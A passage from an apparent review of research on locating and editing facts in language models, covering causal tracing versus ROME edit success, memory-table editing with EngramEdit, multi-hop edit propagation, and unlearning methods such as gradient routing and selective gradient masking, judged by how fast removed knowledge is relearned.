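The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. It should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

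Part of the explanation is that ROME rarely failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried editing methods and goals for which the choice of layer explained much less, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. One of those goals was erasure, which lowers the probability of "Spain" without putting another answer in its place, and tracing showed where to erase a fact no better than where to replace it.

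Editing a layer that doesn't store a fact can still change the model's answer, because every layer adds to the same running vector. If the layers that supply "Spain" raise its score by 10, an edit to another layer that raises the score of "Sweden" by 15 will change the answer, although the original contribution is still there. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit to one layer can override what several others have contributed. In their view, tracing shows where the running vector carries information about a fact, but not where a change will have the most effect. Tracing did correctly identify the last token of the subject's name as the best position for an edit. Their tests covered only short English prompts and two fairly small models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

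An experiment on attention heads shows the same thing more clearly, although it concerns a general tendency to answer truthfully rather than single facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a model with 7 billion weights and 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had identified 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a simple correction to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of correction to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This seems like strong evidence that the chosen heads play a special role in truthfulness.

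Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible correction for each set of heads. Training on either the chosen heads or the random ones worked about as well as training across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each as effective. The original contrast came from a correction that suited the chosen heads better than the random ones. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of location unless the researcher has tried equally hard to make the edit work elsewhere.

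### Writing new facts into a memory table

A lookup table seems a more promising place to edit, because the software can list exactly which entries a name will retrieve. Cai and colleagues used this in EngramEdit, which changes a model's facts through its phrase memory and leaves the backbone alone. One of their test cases changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The method has five steps:

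1. The model writes four other wordings of the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". These matter because a lookup can reach back past the name, so different wordings can retrieve different entries.
2. With all weights fixed, training finds a single vector that makes the model answer "English" when added to the memory's output at the end of the name, in all the wordings.
3. The software lists the phrases of two, three and four tokens that each wording looks up at that position.
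4. It calculates a change for each phrase's vector so that the changes add up to the target in every wording.
5. It adds those changes whenever the phrases occur in a text.

The fourth step handles a whole batch of facts at once, since two facts may share a phrase. It minimises

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of A marks the phrases looked up for one wording, B holds the target changes, and the rows of U are the unknown changes uⱼ to the phrase vectors. The weight λⱼ is larger for short and common phrases, because changing their vectors would affect many unrelated texts.

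Cai and colleagues tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, whose memory has no gate. They derived a version for gated memories like Engram's but ran no experiments with it. The table shows results after 2,000 edits from CounterFact. The first two score columns give the share of prompts for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column gives the share of prompts about other subjects for which it still gave the correct answer the higher probability.

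| Method | What it changes | Edited prompts | New wordings | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| EngramEdit | Phrase vectors | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuning of the memory | Phrase vectors | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| MoEEdit | Experts in layer 7 | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |

The extra wordings explain much of EngramEdit's lead. When Cai and colleagues gave the same wordings to the simpler fine-tuning method, its score on new wordings rose to 90.7%. After 5,000 edits, the model also kept over 96% of its average score on six other language tasks.

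MoEEdit changes the backbone, yet it succeeded on the edited prompts almost as often as EngramEdit. If a successful edit proved that a fact had been stored where the edit was made, the same facts would have been in both the phrase table and the experts of layer 7. The scores for other subjects show that edits to the table do far less damage to other facts. That makes the table a good place to make edits, but it is little evidence of where the model had stored its knowledge of Darrieux.

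### Switching the edits off

Cai and colleagues also checked whether the model was using the new entries. The 2,000 edits had changed the vectors of 9,253 phrases. For each fact, they switched off only that fact's changes, about five on average. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen changes to phrases of the same lengths. Of the 5,850 prompts on which the edits had worked, 5,228 (89%) failed without the fact's own changes, and none failed in the control.

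Like Niu's wrong-expert control, this one is easy to pass, because most of the randomly chosen phrases would not have appeared in the prompt. Still, the 89% is direct evidence that the model gets the new facts from a few known entries.

EngramEdit's success doesn't show that the original facts were in the table. The method leaves the table's trained rows unchanged, keeps its changes in a separate list, and adds them to whatever the rows return. When Cai and colleagues switched the changes off, the model went back on average to preferring the original answers, so the edits had hidden the old facts without removing them. Those facts could have been in the trained rows, in the backbone, or in both. The added vectors enter before the first block, where every later layer can respond to them, so an edit that pushes the model towards "English" could work wherever the original answer, "French", comes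 from.

### Does an edit reach related questions?

If a model has really replaced a fact, it should also change its answers to questions that depend on that fact. For example, someone who changes jobs may now work in a different city. Niu tested this on the invented facts from the knockout experiments. The test compared the looped backbone from those experiments, which processes every input four times, with a conventional 12-layer transformer. It included versions of each with and without a shared memory.

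Niu changed one fact at a time and confirmed that the model gave the new answer when asked directly. Niu then asked a question that the model had answered correctly before the edit and that required both the changed fact and a second one. An answer counted as correct only if it followed from the new fact.

| Design | Edits that carried through, range over five copies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, with memory | 78–92% | 86% |
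| Conventional, with memory | 71–96% | 81% |
| Looped, no memory | 4–30% | 13% |
| Conventional, no memory | 0–3% | 1% |

In both designs without a memory, every edit succeeded when Niu asked for the fact directly, but the edits rarely affected anything else. They would therefore have scored perfectly on a test of direct recall alone. In the looped model with a memory, Niu found that a fact comes from the same expert whether a question asks for it directly or needs it as the second of two steps, so changing that expert can work for both kinds of question.

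The results for the conventional model without a memory may have a different cause. It never learned to answer two-step questions it hadn't seen in training, and the test used questions of the kind it had seen. It had probably memorised many of those answers whole, so changing one of the underlying facts wouldn't change them. The looped model without a memory did learn to combine facts, so memorisation can't fully explain its low score. But Niu did not search that model's weights as thoroughly for the best place to edit, and a better place might exist.

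Editing the memory also changed facts that were not the target. Even the smallest edit, to a single row of one expert, altered between 6% and 30% of the other facts tested in the same expert, compared with about 1.5% of a separate set of unrelated facts elsewhere.

EngramEdit did much worse on two-step questions, which require combining two facts. Cai and colleagues tested it on MQuAKE. In one case from that test, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the UK's head of state, and the question asks for the head of state of Santos's country. The edited model answered 9.5% of two-step questions correctly when it had to reply at once and 36.9% when it could write out its reasoning first.

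The difference between the two memories may explain this. A phrase table can retrieve the entry for "United Kingdom" only if those words are in the text, and the question mentions only Santos. Once the model writes "United Kingdom" as an intermediate step, the lookup can find the second edited fact. Niu's memory chooses its experts from the running vector, which can represent the intermediate answer before the model writes anything. The percentages aren't comparable, since Niu excluded failed edits and questions the model had got wrong beforehand. But these results suggest that when a fact is edited in a table like Engram's, the model has trouble using it in reasoning it doesn't write out.

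### When forgetting is only apparent

Deletion is harder to check than editing because the experimenter has to show that the model no longer stores the fact. As with ablation, a large fall in recall may come from general damage to the model, or the model may still store the fact but be unable to retrieve it.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found both problems when they tried to remove factual knowledge and programming skills from public models with up to 8 billion weights. Some models refused direct questions, or no longer ranked the true completion first, but could still identify the true answer from a list or in a yes-or-no question. Large edits across many layers, meant to remove the ability to program in Perl, caused sudden collapses. Gentler edits to a single layer lowered performance gradually, but at least half of the lost performance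 returned after further training on eight examples. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language, so most of the skill must have survived the edit.

They also tested four methods for finding the right weights or features to remove, and none clearly outperformed edits that were not aimed at any particular place. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about its own method, LOCUS. Leaving out the stage that locates the target ability made the deletion less selective, and the paper calls accurate location the primary factor in the method's success. Both findings can hold if location helps only when the method for finding it is good enough. Even when a deletion lowers scores very selectively, it can leave behind knowledge that a little training would restore.

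### Choosing the place before training

Developers can decide before training where a model will learn something, rather than search for it afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking changes to most of the weights when the model trains on chosen words or documents. The model then learns from that text mainly in a designated region, which the developer can later delete.

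In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight feed-forward layers. After training, they deleted those neurons. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general web text to repair the damage, and for 20 steps on two virology documents to see whether the knowledge would return. The table gives the loss on other documents, where a higher loss means worse predictions.

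| Text | Before deletion | Just after deletion | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology and related biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Just after the deletion, the model's performance had fallen on virology, but it had fallen further on everything else. Anyone who tested only virology would have mistaken this general damage for selective forgetting. Further training reversed nearly nine tenths of the increase in virology loss, leaving an increase of 0.182 for virology and 0.032 for general text. This difference is the evidence of selective removal. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation hardly changed this difference, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

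Routing also affected text that Cloud and colleagues had not marked. In a small model trained on children's stories, they tried to remove knowledge of forests and trees. When they marked only some of the relevant stories, deleting the region caused more forgetting than removing the marked stories from the training data, but the model also performed worse on other stories. They call this effect on unmarked text absorption. Once the region has learned features useful for forest stories, the model uses it for unmarked ones too, and is less likely to learn the same things elsewhere.

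### How quickly does the knowledge return?

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block for biology. Training followed three rules:

- On biology articles, the whole model runs, but only the designated weights change.
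- On a tenth of the other articles, the designated weights are zero, and the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On all remaining articles, training proceeds normally.

After training, the researchers permanently set the designated weights to zero. One training rule stops the other weights from learning from articles marked as biology, and another guards against co-adaptation. Engram-27B's training had neither safeguard.

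For comparison, Shilov and colleagues trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model was worse at predicting biology than either of them, but it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the second model. On general topics, its loss was only slightly higher than that of a normally trained model, a difference equivalent to training with about 5% less compute.

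They then tried to restore each model's knowledge of biology by training it on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained normally from the start. One of the models they retrained had been trained normally and then put through RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text.

| How the researchers removed biology | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
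|---|---|---|
| RMU after normal training | 50 | 13 million |
| No biology articles in training | 325 | 85 million |
| No biology or related articles in training | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning speed is a useful test because a model that has truly lost a subject should need about as much training to relearn it as a model that was never trained on it. The RMU model needed about a seventh as much, so it had evidently kept most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. The masked model took as long as the model trained on the fewest relevant articles.

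The standard is imperfect because articles on other topics also contain some biology. A generally weak model might also relearn slowly for that reason alone. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, so that they were as weak on general topics as the masked model, and then retrained them. In the later stages of retraining, the masked model recovered at about the same rate as one trained without biology articles. This suggests that its final resistance to relearning was close to, but no stronger than, that of ordinary filtering.

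The experiment measured only how well the models predicted text, so it doesn't show which questions about biology they could still answer. The models were also small. In a separate experiment on removing Spanish from models trained on children's stories in two languages, the researchers deliberately left some Spanish text unmarked. When a fifth of it was unmarked (144 million tokens), the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as a normal model would from about 1 million tokens. This leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

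Moving knowledge after it has spread through a model is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous biological knowledge in a trained mixture-of-experts model into new experts, which the developers could then remove. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge after the new experts were removed. Masking can control where new knowledge is stored, but it doesn't change the copies already in other weights. Adding two techniques to draw the knowledge out of the original experts lowered the score to 64.3%, before a final clean-up stage.
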